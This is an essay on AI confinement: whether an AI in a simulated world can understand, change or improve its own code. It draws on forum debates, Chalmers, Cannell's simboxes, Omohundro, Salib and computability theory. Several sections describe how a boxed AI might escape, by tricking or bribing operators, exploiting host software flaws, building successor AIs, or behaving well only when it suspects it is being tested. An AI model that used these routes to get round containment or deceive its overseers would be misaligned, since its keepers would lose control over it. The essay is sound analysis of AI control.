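# Can a Simulated AI Be Kept from Understanding or Changing Its Own Code?

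## What the argument says and the terms it needs

AI confinement, or boxing, is the practice of running an artificial intelligence where it can affect only a limited set of things. In one strict version, the AI perceives and acts in a simulated world, which is an environment computed by a program, with its own objects and rules. Some people conclude that an AI in such a world could never improve itself, because it cannot see or touch its own code. Others answer that confinement limits what an AI can reach without changing its ability. The question matters in practice because developers routinely train and test AI systems in games and restricted computing environments. It also raises the philosophical question of what a mind can learn about itself from the inside.

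An early version of the disagreement appeared in February 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Someone asked what useful information people could get out of a superintelligent AI in a virtual world with no clue about how to contact anyone outside. Another participant replied that they had given up on the idea. Even in a very simple world nothing like ours, they wrote, the AI would still have its own source code, or could at least observe its own behavior and think about it. They were worried about what this would reveal to the AI rather than about self-improvement. Any AI would presumably be a huge program, and a huge program contains a lot of information about how clever its authors are and how they think.

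One reply was that the AI would not necessarily have access to its source code. Assuming that it would, according to the reply, is like supposing that a clever enough brain in a vat could work out its anatomy by introspection alone, that is, by learning about its internal states from those states and not from outside information. The comparison has some force, since anatomists needed microscopes and other people's brains to discover neurons. But it leaves open what an AI's "anatomy" consists of, where its makers keep it, and how much of it the AI would need to know to get better at anything.

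### A game character and its parts

Suppose a neural network controls a woodcutter in a village game. Several times a second, the game program draws the scene from the woodcutter's position. A second program passes the picture to the network, along with an instruction to bring ten logs to the mill. The network performs a long series of multiplications and additions on the picture and outputs a short text, such as a command to hold down the W key. The second program turns the text into a key press, the game program moves the woodcutter a step forward, and the cycle repeats.

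The village is the simulated world. The host is the computer and software that run the village from outside it. Programmers wrote the game, and the routine that does the network's arithmetic, as human-readable text called source code, which other software translates into the machine instructions that the computer runs. What the network has learned about trees is stored in its weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, and not in the source code. There may be billions of weights, and they were set by a training process, not chosen by a programmer. The process adjusted them bit by bit until the woodcutter played well. The scaffold is the go-between program that feeds in pictures, keeps a record of earlier steps and converts text into key presses. If the studio also limits the whole assembly to certain files and blocks it from the internet, the studio has put it in a sandbox.

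A sandbox and a simulation are different things, though people in this debate often use the terms interchangeably. A sandbox doesn't have to simulate a world, and a simulated world can fail to contain an AI if a bug in the game lets an unusual series of key presses run instructions on the host computer.

Systems much like the woodcutter exist. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent that plays commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky through the same channels as a human player. The agent receives 720p video frames and produces text, which software converts into mouse movements, clicks and presses of 96 keyboard keys. It gets no privileged information from the game, such as its underlying state. Its network is a version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, that the team trained further on recorded play.

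A neural network's source code is comparatively short, and the same source code can run an expert player or a hopeless one, depending on the weights. The 2010 participant's picture of an AI as one enormous hand-written program whose text would reveal its authors is therefore misleading for neural networks. In the argument below, an AI's "code" has to mean its source code, weights and scaffold together. Otherwise, an AI that rewrote everything it had learned but left its source code alone would not count as having changed its code.

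### Reading, understanding, changing, improving

Much of the confusion comes from treating four things as one: an AI reading its code, understanding it, changing it and becoming more capable. An AI can easily do some of these without the others.

If the studio painted the woodcutter's weights on a long wall in the village, the woodcutter could read them but would probably learn almost nothing from them. *Responses to o4-mini-high's final criticisms of the post*, a forum post in which a writer answers criticisms from an OpenAI model, includes a similar objection, that a language model could hardly trace causes and effects through its own weights when people struggle to do that even for small networks. The objection shows why being able to read the weights is far from understanding what they do, but it is about difficulty, and what is too difficult for today's researchers and models may become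 possible later.

A different limit comes up in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a forum post about a hypothetical question-answering system that reasons about itself exactly as it reasons about anything else in the world. With read-only access to the internet, the system might find news stories about a famous oracle on a supercomputer, and perhaps even the oracle's source code. It could then work out a good deal about how such a machine behaves. But it could not predict itself perfectly, because it would have to simulate itself, including the part that does the simulating, and so on without end. Partial understanding is still possible and may be enough to make an improvement, just as a mechanic can tune an engine without predicting its every vibration.

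An AI can also gain some understanding of itself without reading its own weights. If it has learned from textbooks on neural networks, it may know roughly how systems of its kind work without ever having had access to any of its weights. Engineers could even use hardware to prevent reading, by building the network into a chip with no wires for getting the weights out. Nobody, including the makers, could then copy the weights, and the woodcutter would fell trees just as well.

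Changing requires neither of the other two. A training process alters billions of weights, and the engineers who start it need not know what any particular weight does. Overwriting the weights with random numbers would also change them, and would ruin the woodcutter. Becoming more capable is also distinct from changing. *SIMA 2* describes an agent whose input at each moment includes recent frames, earlier instructions and its own earlier reasoning. Such an agent can discover that a door opens inward and use that fact a minute later without any change to its weights.

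### The argument in six steps

The people who find the argument persuasive seldom write it out in full. In full it goes like this:

1. A simulated AI can act only on simulated things.
2. Its code is not one of them.
3. So it cannot change its code.
4. It perceives only simulated things, so it cannot inspect or understand its code.
5. Becoming more capable requires changing its code.
6. So it cannot become more capable.

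The first three steps are consistent if step 1 is clarified. It has to mean that the AI affects the host only in the ways the rules of the game allow, not that it has no effect on the host, because whenever the woodcutter moves a log, some values in the host's memory change. Step 1 is then a claim about how well the studio built the game, and a bug could make it false.

Step 4 contains two conclusions that need different support. The first, that the woodcutter cannot inspect its code, follows if it only ever perceives the village and its weights are not displayed there. The second, that it cannot understand its code, follows only if the village is also its sole source of knowledge. *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, another forum post, suggests what meeting that condition would take. It proposes raising a community of AIs in a virtual universe where they would believe they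 were human. Information would enter that universe once, at its construction, and afterwards could only leave. The designers might even alter the science so that brains in the simulated world appeared far more powerful than real ones. An AI there could study a simulated brain carefully and learn nothing about the network that produced its own thoughts.

Readers of the post were unconvinced. One suggested asking whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult in the same way. The author replied that an AI that doesn't know it has creators is in a very different position from one that knows about its box, and might not have enough information to tell whether there is a box at all. Neither side had evidence beyond analogy. But keeping an AI ignorant of its creators is a strict condition, and agents like SIMA 2 don't come close to meeting it. SIMA 2 was built on a Gemini model already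 trained on data far broader than any game, and the SIMA Team kept non-gameplay data in the training mixture to preserve the model's general abilities. An agent trained this way can see only a village and still know a fair amount about neural networks.

The argument is weakest in the move from step 5 to step 6. *SIMA 2* also reports "open-ended self-improvement", in which the agent enters a game it has not seen before, one Gemini-based model sets it tasks, another scores its attempts, and the agent learns new skills from the experience. The agent never acts on its own weights, which are not in the game. A training process outside the game changes them. So the agent's code may well have had to change for the agent to improve, without the agent having to change it. Step 5 does not separate these two claims, and step 6 requires that the agent had to make the change itself.

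A defender of the argument can say that this hardly counts as self-improvement, since engineers built the training process and can switch it off. That seems fair, but it narrows the conclusion to the claim that a simulated AI cannot become more capable by changing its own code without help. This leaves open whether it could become more capable by other means. The general reply that a sandbox limits access and not ability raises the same question.

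### Where the AI's workings sit

Step 2 is the claim that the AI's code is not a simulated thing. Whether this is true depends on how the builders set up the simulation, and three arrangements give three different answers.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, uses two characters to draw the main contrast. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it through a screen, acts on it through a controller, and can treat himself as an unchanging atom because he is not part of what he is thinking about. Emmy lives inside her environment and is made of the same pieces as everything else in it. She can therefore think about herself as an object, and she can improve herself because she has parts that her actions can affect.

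An AI in Emmy's position is an embedded AI, and step 2 is false for embedded AIs. A simple example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each on or off, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbors. Hobbyists have built working computers out of its patterns, so in principle someone could build a neural network the same way. The network would be a region of the grid, and another pattern could drift into it and alter it. If the embedded AI could steer such patterns, it could change its own workings. It would still be confined to the simulation, because nothing it did on the grid would rewrite the rule or the host's software.

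Embedding is rare in practice, partly because the environment has to be large enough to hold the AI. According to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, most games and simulated environments are much smaller than the AI, whereas reality is large enough to contain a plausible account of how the AI came to exist. For example, a simulated village that takes up less memory than the woodcutter's weights can't contain the woodcutter's brain.

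Alexei is in the position of a separately run AI, which a computer runs beside its world, so nothing in that world is its "brain". Step 2 is true of such an AI. The philosopher David Chalmers has described virtual worlds whose inhabitants have minds of this sort. The woodcutter and SIMA 2 are also run separately, as are most agents in standard reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that work on single agents in that field typically assumes a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels for actions and observations.

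The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true world is not among the possibilities the first one considers. Something like step 4 therefore holds mathematically for AIXI, since it has no hypothesis in which it appears exactly as it is. The result does not carry over to the woodcutter, because any AI that engineers can run is computable, and its hypotheses can include a world that contains a program like itself.

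The remaining arrangement is the usual one for language-model agents. A company keeps the model's weights on its own servers. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it in a sandbox on another machine and returns the output as text. The sandbox contains ordinary files and programs, so "simulated things" in step 1 has to become "things in the sandbox". Step 2 is then true of the weights, which are on a different computer, but it may be false of the scaffold. If the developers left the working copy of the agent's instructions or tools in the sandbox, the agent can edit part of itself. For such an agent, step 2 has to be checked separately for each part.

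An AI can also move from one arrangement to another without any change to its network. The SIMA Team hopes that skills from virtual worlds will carry over to robots. A robot's onboard computer is an object in the robot's surroundings, so a network installed on it would have a location there, though it had none in any of its games. Step 2 would then no longer be true.

### What counts as "itself"

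In 2013 participants in another LessWrong discussion argued over whether a designer could simply forbid an AI to modify itself. One of them imagined an AI made of separate parts: a thinking routine that works on questions, a database of beliefs, and a decision routine that picks from a list of options. "Cannot modify itself" would then have a definite meaning, namely that no option on the list would ever involve changing the AI's code, or changing its beliefs in unapproved ways.

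Others objected that an AI is just code, so an AI that can write code can modify itself. The proposer answered that writing code and replacing part of oneself with it are separate abilities, and that the design would remove only the second. The thinking routine might write a program and store it in the database, but the program would remain an idle belief there. The proposer was right about this, and the distinction is the same as the one between understanding and changing.

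Another objection was harder to answer. One participant told the proposer to "unpack the word 'itself'", because version A of an AI could leave its own code alone and still act on the world in ways that create version B, and it would do this better if it knew how to design B. Someone else said that an AI that cannot modify its own code can write a new one that can modify its own. The proposer conceded part of this, agreeing that an AI outside its box could find a computer and upload new code to it, which would amount to self-modification. But the plan was to make the AI safe before letting it out.

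Demski and Garrabrant use the name "robust delegation" for the problem of how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals, and they include the case where an agent makes a large improvement to itself. Whether the better system is a new version of the old one or a separate program makes little difference to what the agent wants done, but it matters a lot for the six steps, because they concern only the AI's own code. A language-model agent that can write and run programs in its sandbox might train a small new model there while its own weights, on another machine, stayed unchanged. Steps 1 to 3 would all be true of this agent.

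## Thought experiments about minds in virtual worlds

In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a scenario much like that of an AI that trains a new model in its sandbox while its own weights stay fixed. His subject was how AI might come to exceed human intelligence, and he wanted this to happen inside a simulation. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he considered four routes. He called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and he thought that copying a human brain would not extend past the human level. He thought simulated evolution was both the likeliest route and the safest. Evolution had produced intelligence once, so a faster version in a virtual world might do so again and then keep going, with people watching from outside.

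Simulated evolution, like SIMA 2's training, changes the AI from outside its world. A program could copy the weights of the best woodcutters with small random changes, delete the rest, and repeat. Chalmers therefore started from nearly the opposite assumption to that of the six-step argument. He expected AI to improve most inside the virtual world, and he worried about what would get out.

### A world from which nothing leaks

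Chalmers published the full argument in 2010. He used "singularity" to mean a rapid succession of AI systems in which each generation designs a more intelligent one, and he described an ideal version that would be leakproof. The designers would choose the laws of the simulated world so that no action inside it could let anything out. There would be no equivalent of the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which lets a character leave the simulation. The AIs could do what they liked in their world, including building better AIs, while people studied them and decided whether any were safe to release.

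He then argued that the ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. People would build such a world to get something from it, even if only to watch, and watching lets information out. The watchers can also let an AI out by connecting it to the internet or giving it a robot body. An AI that can talk to them can offer cures for diseases in return for access. Even without talking to them, an AI that has read human books can work out what would impress an observer and behave accordingly. So the designers also have to keep information from getting in, but they can't keep out all of it because the world itself contains hints about them. Chalmers joked about an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, who would study their world's flaws to find its creators' weaknesses. He concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to get out almost certainly would.

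The strength of that conclusion depends heavily on what Chalmers meant by superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his argument, he defined it as being as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. With a gap that large, the conclusion nearly follows from the definition. It is much less informative about an AI that is somewhat cleverer than its keepers. Chalmers thought virtual worlds could hold early systems for a while, so he recommended building AI in them.

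The escape he described also relies on people, and it shows a gap in the six steps. Suppose the woodcutter spells out a message in logs, and a programmer reads it and agrees to give the woodcutter control of its own weights. The woodcutter has acted only on simulated things, as step 1 requires, but it can now change its code, so step 3 fails.

One way to block this path is to leave the simulation unobserved. Chalmers expected most simulations to be unobserved, because researchers would leave millions of them running overnight and collect statistics at the end. He thought the greatest danger of leakage came from the observed ones. But an AI that nobody observes is of little use, and even collecting statistics lets a little information out.

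### Minds computed beside their world

Chalmers compared two ways of building a virtual world. In the first, a program simulates physics in enough detail that brains can be made of the world's own matter, which would take enormous computing power. In the second, one process runs a fairly simple physics and another runs the minds, as in the woodcutter's village.

Suppose surgeons in the village open a skull and find whatever the game's artists put there, which may be nothing. They notice that a villager with an empty skull plans the harvest as well as anyone. When a villager decides to raise an arm, the arm goes up, and no earlier event in the village's physics explains the movement. Chalmers thought such people would probably become Cartesian dualists, who believe, as René Descartes did, that mind and body are two different kinds of thing.

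Chalmers first made this argument in 1990. The philosopher Richard Brown later pointed out that the story works equally well if the villagers have no conscious experience. Chalmers agreed and suggested the name "process dualism" for the general case, in which one process drives the inhabitants' behavior and a separate one drives their environment. Villagers who believed in process dualism would be right. This is a problem for step 4, the claim that an AI that perceives only simulated things cannot understand its code. The surgeons have perceived only simulated things, yet they have learned that their own workings are outside the village, although they can't tell from an empty skull whether the missing part is a soul or a computer.

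Knowing this doesn't help them improve. In a world of the first kind, a surgeon could operate on a brain and see whether the patient got cleverer. The village surgeons have nothing to operate on, so Chalmers concluded that the second design makes it harder for AIs to access and enhance their own processes. To make self-enhancement possible, the designers would have to supply a special way to monitor and reprogram the minds, unlike anything people have for their own brains. Chalmers took the prospect of runaway improvement seriously, and his conclusion is close to the first half of the six-step argument.

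But Chalmers wrote only that this would be "harder", and he named an exception. The villagers could build computers in their world and design an AI to run on them. This AI would be embedded, with its workings in the village, where the villagers could study and rewrite them. If the world's objects include switches that can flip other switches, patient villagers can eventually assemble a computer. It would be slow, because the host has to compute what every simulated switch does. For reasons like this, Chalmers expected improvement inside a virtual world to be limited while human computing power is limited.

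The villagers would not have to understand their own minds to do this. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, objected that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution and machine learning can take a route quite different from the one human intelligence took. Even if the villagers believed they had souls, they could run an evolutionary search on their wooden computer and produce a system more intelligent than themselves.

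It is unclear how far they would get. Chalmers relied on his proportionality thesis, that within a certain class of systems a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. If returns diminish instead, each new machine in the village is a smaller advance on the last, and progress may level off. Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on this issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. So the exception refutes the claim that a simulated AI with locked code can bring about no improvement at all, but it does not establish that the improvement would be large.

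### Raising minds that have no reason to suspect

The village surgeons might guess that a computer runs their minds if they knew what computers were. Jacob Cannell has twice proposed ways to keep such a guess from seeming reasonable. His 2010 proposal, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, describes a sealed universe of AIs that take themselves for humans. The operators could pause and rewind time there and listen to any AI's inner monologue. Cannell wanted this world to be so consistent that believing in creators would be irrational, but he did not want to forbid the AIs to think about creators.

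Cannell's main example was AIXI, the theoretical agent that favors short explanations, confined to the game Pac-Man. A short program can account for the maze and the ghosts, but so can a much longer one that describes a universe in which apes evolve, invent computers and write Pac-Man. If the longer program needs 1,000 more bits, AIXI gives it 2^1000 times less weight. Further play cannot change this ratio, since both programs predict the same observations. Cannell concluded that even an ideal reasoner could not find out about people from inside the game.

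This works only if the longer program can't explain anything in the game in fewer bits than the short one. The real Pac-Man displays cherries and strawberries, which nothing else in the game explains. The short program has to specify each picture in full, while a program describing a universe that already contains fruit, and people who like it, can save a few of those bits. The saving is tiny in Pac-Man, but in a world detailed enough to hold a civilization, it could exceed the extra bits needed to describe an outside universe, and AIXI would then favor the explanation that includes designers. Pac-Man is a poor guide to such a world because it contains so little. An AI also doesn't need to be certain before it acts. One commenter noted that the hero of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who unknowingly lives on a television set, only noticed that something was suspicious and kept investigating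 it.

Another commenter argued that only a universe with a very simple starting point would look undesigned, and that computing one from its beginning to the appearance of civilization would take far too long. If the designers used approximations to save time, the inhabitants could find traces of them. Cannell replied that known physics supplies the simple starting point and that the simulation could begin only a few generations back. Starting that late would save a great deal of computing, but the designers would have to fake a consistent past, including fossils and old letters.

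Scientific instruments raise a similar problem. A critic wrote that games look realistic partly because most of them don't let the player build a microscope. Cannell answered that an eye takes in only so much information per second, whether it looks at the stars or into a microscope, so the host needs to compute fine detail only where someone is looking. He added that the dreaming brain already produces convincing worlds. But dreamers rarely check what they see against earlier records. If two simulated scientists examine the same crystal ten years apart, the details the host makes up for the second have to match the first one's records, and the number of records keeps growing. This is a hard engineering problem, but nothing in the exchange shows that it can't be solved.

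The most damaging objection was to Cannell's hope that AIs in the sealed universe would do research for the people outside. A critic replied that a cure for cancer discovered in a world that doesn't quite match ours would probably not work here, so people would have to test everything again. Cannell had already conceded that too much tampering with the science would make the AIs less useful. He suggested separate worlds, some for brain research, where computers lag far behind, and others for computer research, where only the neuroscience is false. But he also wanted the AIs to have a design loosely inspired by the human brain. AIs that studied true neuroscience would therefore learn partly how their own minds work, and any false neuroscience they were given instead would be no use to people outside.

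By 2022 Cannell had changed the purpose, which removes much of the difficulty. His *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes "simboxes", simulated worlds for testing whether a type of AI is both capable and altruistic before anyone releases it. For most of the AIs, little more than a score would leave the simulation. The worlds would be low-tech, with magic replacing technology as a difficult puzzle that rewards inventive minds with power over others. The AIs would grow up without words for computation or simulation. Their senses would be tuned to their own world, so an AI raised in a cartoon world would have no more reason to believe in our reality than we have to believe in a fourth dimension of space.

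Cannell thought the risk of such an AI breaking out was close to zero. He wrote that a genius put in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. Plato is not a very reassuring example, because the *Republic*, written long before computers, describes prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for reality. Cannell himself worried less that the AIs would hack their way out than that they would invent religions with a divine judge. An AI that thinks its life is a test has a reason to behave well, which would spoil the test. He wrote that human cultures have arrived at such beliefs again and again. Simulated minds might therefore come to suspect, without evidence, that someone made their world, but they would learn nothing about their weights from that suspicion.

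Cannell's confidence also depends on how the AI learned what it knows. He conceded that a moderately superhuman AI that was trained on much of the internet and knew about simulations could be hard to contain, and he advised against trying. This rules out SIMA 2 and every other agent built on a model trained on extensive material about computers. Simboxes are meant for AI that developers would have to train from scratch, in worlds written for the purpose.

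### Recognizing the real world

Some AI researchers have suggested training an AI in a small simulation, releasing it into a larger one, and repeating this until it could never be sure that it had reached reality. It might then behave well in case its real makers were still watching. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea in *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* because they think an AI could recognize reality when it got there.

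Besides the size of the real world, they point to how other people would react to the AI. Suppose it makes a stock trade of superhuman quality, and over the next day people respond with a billion trades. Operators could easily invent a billion ordinary trades, but it would be much harder to invent the particular trades that a whole market of people would have made in response to a move none of them could have thought of. Another sign of reality is that the laws of physics are simple and seem to make up a complete world that could have produced the AI, whereas a game looks like a game with an AI added to it.

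These signs would help an AI that has left a simulation and has something to compare it with. An AI that has spent its whole existence in the village has no such comparison and can't use the trading test. It can still ask whether its world could have produced it. The village surgeons can answer that when they open a skull and find no physical basis for the mind, as they would if the AI had been grafted onto a game. So the design that best hides an AI's code also reveals that the code is somewhere else. An embedded AI would find its workings where it expected them and might never wonder whether anything exists outside its world, but it could alter those workings.

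Whether the surgeons would draw the right conclusion depends on what else they know. With Cannell's precautions, they would probably settle on souls as the explanation. An AI that had learned about video games from human text would think of the host computer almost immediately. Neither the surgeons nor that AI would have seen any of their own weights. In the story "That Alien Message", minds deduce a great deal about an outside world from the signals it sends them. Cannell said his plan differed because his worlds would receive nothing from outside after they were built.

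### Whether a sealed world could produce a clever mind

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, argued in 2012 that a closed-off mind would not become very intelligent, because intelligence depends on having a body and acting in a rich environment. He added that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it leveled off. Everyone discussed so far has instead assumed that an AI could become very intelligent in a virtual world, and has argued about what it would do next.

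Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture matter, designers can build them in. They could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or use more computing power to simulate its surroundings too. His rough guess was that embodiment and interaction with an environment might add a century to the work. He said Heylighen's only argument about values was that they need a rich environmental context, which is no problem for an AI that has one.

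This seems right as an answer to the claim that no virtual world will do, but it is less satisfying if the world must also be leakproof. If the designers import human books and customs to make the village richer, they let in the information Chalmers wanted to keep out. If they leave the inhabitants to develop their own culture, they have to pay for the computing, perhaps over many simulated generations. The safest worlds would then tend to produce the least capable minds, at least until computing became very cheap. Cannell accepted something like this when he wrote that what an AI can do in practice depends completely on its training data.

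DeepMind's AlphaZero is a limited counterexample to Heylighen's claim. In 2017 it learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no body and no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. Its closed world did not limit how well it played. But it could learn only the skills those games require, so it is little evidence about general intelligence.

Heylighen's objection and the six-step argument both lead to the conclusion that a confined AI will not get far, but for different reasons, so the objection does not support the argument. If Heylighen was right, a richer village would make the woodcutter cleverer even if its code stayed as inaccessible as before, and giving it full control of its code in an empty world would do little good.

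### Whether a locked-out AI would try to get in

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that designers who lock an AI out of its own code shouldn't rely on it never trying to get in. He claimed that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. He reasoned that a chess robot wins more games with better algorithms, so it has a reason to improve them even though nobody gave it that goal, and that the same applies to almost any other aim.

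He then considered an owner who locks up the hardware and doesn't tell the system how to reach its machine code. He wrote that an intelligent system would treat such obstacles as further problems to solve in pursuit of its goals. It might look for weaknesses in the software that runs it, or trick a human operator into making the changes. If the designers gave it a revulsion to changing its machine code, it could build an improved version of itself or hand the difficult calculations to outside assistants. It could also write a set of instructions for itself to follow, then revise them without touching the machine code.

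Omohundro's argument makes two assumptions that may not hold for the woodcutter. One is that the system knows it has code and hardware to unlock. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro described a self-improving system as having a model of its own program and of the hardware it runs on. A woodcutter raised in one of Cannell's worlds has no model of either. It can want more logs at the mill without ever thinking that a better mind would fetch them faster, though a woodcutter with SIMA 2's background could think of this.

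The other assumption is that the system wants to improve, which depends a lot on its goal. In his talk, Omohundro said self-improvement is so valuable because it helps a system over its entire future. An AI that only has to bring ten logs to the mill has a very short future to plan for, and would finish long before a search for flaws in the game's software could help. An AI that wants as many logs as possible forever would have much longer to benefit from that search.

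An AI that understands its situation and wants to change its code still needs a way to reach that code. If the woodcutter can only press keys, and no sequence of key presses affects the host, then wanting to get out makes no difference. Omohundro was describing a contest between measures and countermeasures, which an AI can lose. His argument is stronger for workarounds that stay inside the virtual world, such as building an assistant, because they require neither a software flaw nor a gullible operator. These workarounds are also much the same as Chalmers's exception. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to express them mathematically.

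In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argued that an AI would not want to improve itself even if it could. He applied the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI to an AI that is thinking of creating one. For example, an AI that makes paper clips might build a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system might start dismantling the old one's hardware for the metal. Giving the new system the same goal may not help, because if each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the new system is a stronger rival to the old one.

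The AI could instead retrain itself, so that a single system keeps a single goal. Salib replied that training doesn't reliably produce the goal it rewards. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, including the useless ones. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips by bending wire might come to value the bending. Its retrained version might come to value casting paper clips from molten metal, and would then be a failure by the old version's standards.

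Salib argued that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and ensuring that an improved version keeps its goals. He thought recognizing the danger was the easiest and keeping the goals the hardest, so he expected AIs to reach roughly human level and prefer to stop there until they could preserve their goals. He thought they might even cooperate to avoid an arms race among themselves. But he acknowledged that people can keep improving AI whether or not it approves. His argument is also weaker for modest changes such as faster hardware, which he described as relatively low-risk, though not safe.

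Salib's argument doesn't support the six steps, because Salib grants that the AI could improve itself and argues only that it would choose not to. Like Omohundro's argument, it also depends on the AI understanding its own situation. An AI raised in ignorance of what it is would lack both the motive Omohundro described and the caution Salib described. If the villagers had never heard that a thinking machine could be dangerous, they would have no reason to stop building one.

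### What an imagined village can settle

One consistent story in which something happens is enough to refute the claim that it cannot happen. The story of the villagers who design an AI on a computer of their own therefore refutes the claim that locked code rules out every kind of improvement. Thought experiments are much less useful for estimating how likely something is. Chalmers thought escape was almost certain and Cannell thought it was almost impossible. Both could be right, because Chalmers imagined a mind as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's, while Cannell imagined one that had never heard of a computer.

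Real AIs fall somewhere between the two, and for them the answer depends on quantities that thought experiments can't determine. One is how much slower a computer runs when it is made of simulated parts, which can be calculated for a given world. Another is how much an AI of a given ability can work out about itself from a given amount of evidence, which researchers will mostly have to find by experiment.

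## What mathematics says about programs that know or change themselves

Parts of the argument about simulated minds rest on theorems or simple calculations instead of thought experiments. Most of the theorems come from computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot do in principle. They usually assume a computer that can always get more memory. A village simulated on a real machine has limited memory, which sometimes changes the conclusions.

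### Programs that contain their own description

A program that holds a complete copy of its own text seems impossible, since the copy would have to hold a copy, and so on. But these two lines of Python do it:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The output is exactly those two lines. The first line stores a template with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The program doesn't need an endless series of copies because it uses the same text twice, once as the template and once to fill the gap.

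The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, now known as his second recursion theorem. Anything a program could do if someone handed it its own text, some program can do without being handed anything. In symbols, for every computable function f there is a program e such that, for every input x,

e(x) = f(e, x)

where the e on the right is the program's own text. If f ignores x and returns e, the result is a self-printing program. If f counts the characters in e and adds x, the result is a program that adds its own length to any number.

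*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) gives a short proof that uses the same trick as the Python program. Let s(t) be the program that, on input x, runs program t on the pair (t, x). Let k be a program that, on the pair (t, x), computes f(s(t), x). Let e = s(k). On input x, e runs k on (k, x), which gives f(s(k), x) = f(e, x).

So a confined program can hold a full description of itself. A woodcutter built this way would have its code available even if it could observe only trees. But the theorem only proves that a suitable e exists for each f, and doesn't give an arbitrary program any way to discover its own text. A program that prints 0 and stops contains no description of itself and has no way to get one. The woodcutter would have a description only if the studio had put one in, and further training would make it out of date by changing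 the weights.

A program also can't check from the inside whether its stored description is correct. Suppose someone adds a third line containing only a comment, which Python ignores, to the Python program. The program still prints the original two lines, but they are no longer its full text. To find the mistake, it would need access to the file it came from.

### Why behavior does not reveal code

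An AI with no stored description could try to infer its code by watching what it does. These two programs show the difficulty:

```
def total_a(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2

def total_b(n):
    return sum(range(n + 1))
```

Both programs return the sum of the numbers from 1 to n for any whole number n from 0 up. One multiplies and divides, and the other adds the numbers one at a time. Somebody who had seen every output of one of them could not tell which it was. As Wolpert notes, infinitely many programs compute any given function. Different neural networks can also compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behavior. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10^158 ways, so the woodcutter could not work out its exact weights from its own behavior, however clever it was.

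The two programs differ in speed, since total_b takes longer when n is large. But the woodcutter can measure time only by the village's clock. If the game waits for the network's answer before drawing the next frame, the woodcutter can't tell a slow calculation from a fast one.

Wolpert describes a more extreme case using fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it. A host could run a whole world encrypted this way. The inhabitants would notice nothing unusual, but operators who had lost the key would see what looked like random noise.

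An AI that has seen only some of its own behavior knows even less, because it can't be sure what it would do in other situations. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example with a family of eight rules that look at the last three binary digits of a number and answer 0 or 1. One rule answers 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1. Another copies the third digit from the end. Both answer 0, 1 and 1 for the numbers 3, 5 and 6, but they disagree about the number 1. Background knowledge makes a large difference. A learner that knows the rule is one of these eight can work out its answer for every number from the answers for 1, 2 and 4. An AI that has read about neural networks has a much weaker form of the same advantage, because it can rule out many explanations of its behavior that fit its observations.

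### Writing a new program instead

The woodcutter may not need its own code if it can write a better AI from scratch. This was Chalmers's exception for computers built inside the world. It rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that a single machine can run any program it receives as data. A village computer of this kind, whether built from wood or water pipes, could therefore run any AI that the host could run, given enough memory and time.

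In a related result, Wolpert proves that if a world contains a general-purpose computer with expandable memory, that computer can simulate any world whose future is computable. In principle, it could simulate the host and the woodcutter's network. But the villagers would have to know what program and starting state to load, and the theorem doesn't provide that information. They wouldn't need it to design a different AI.

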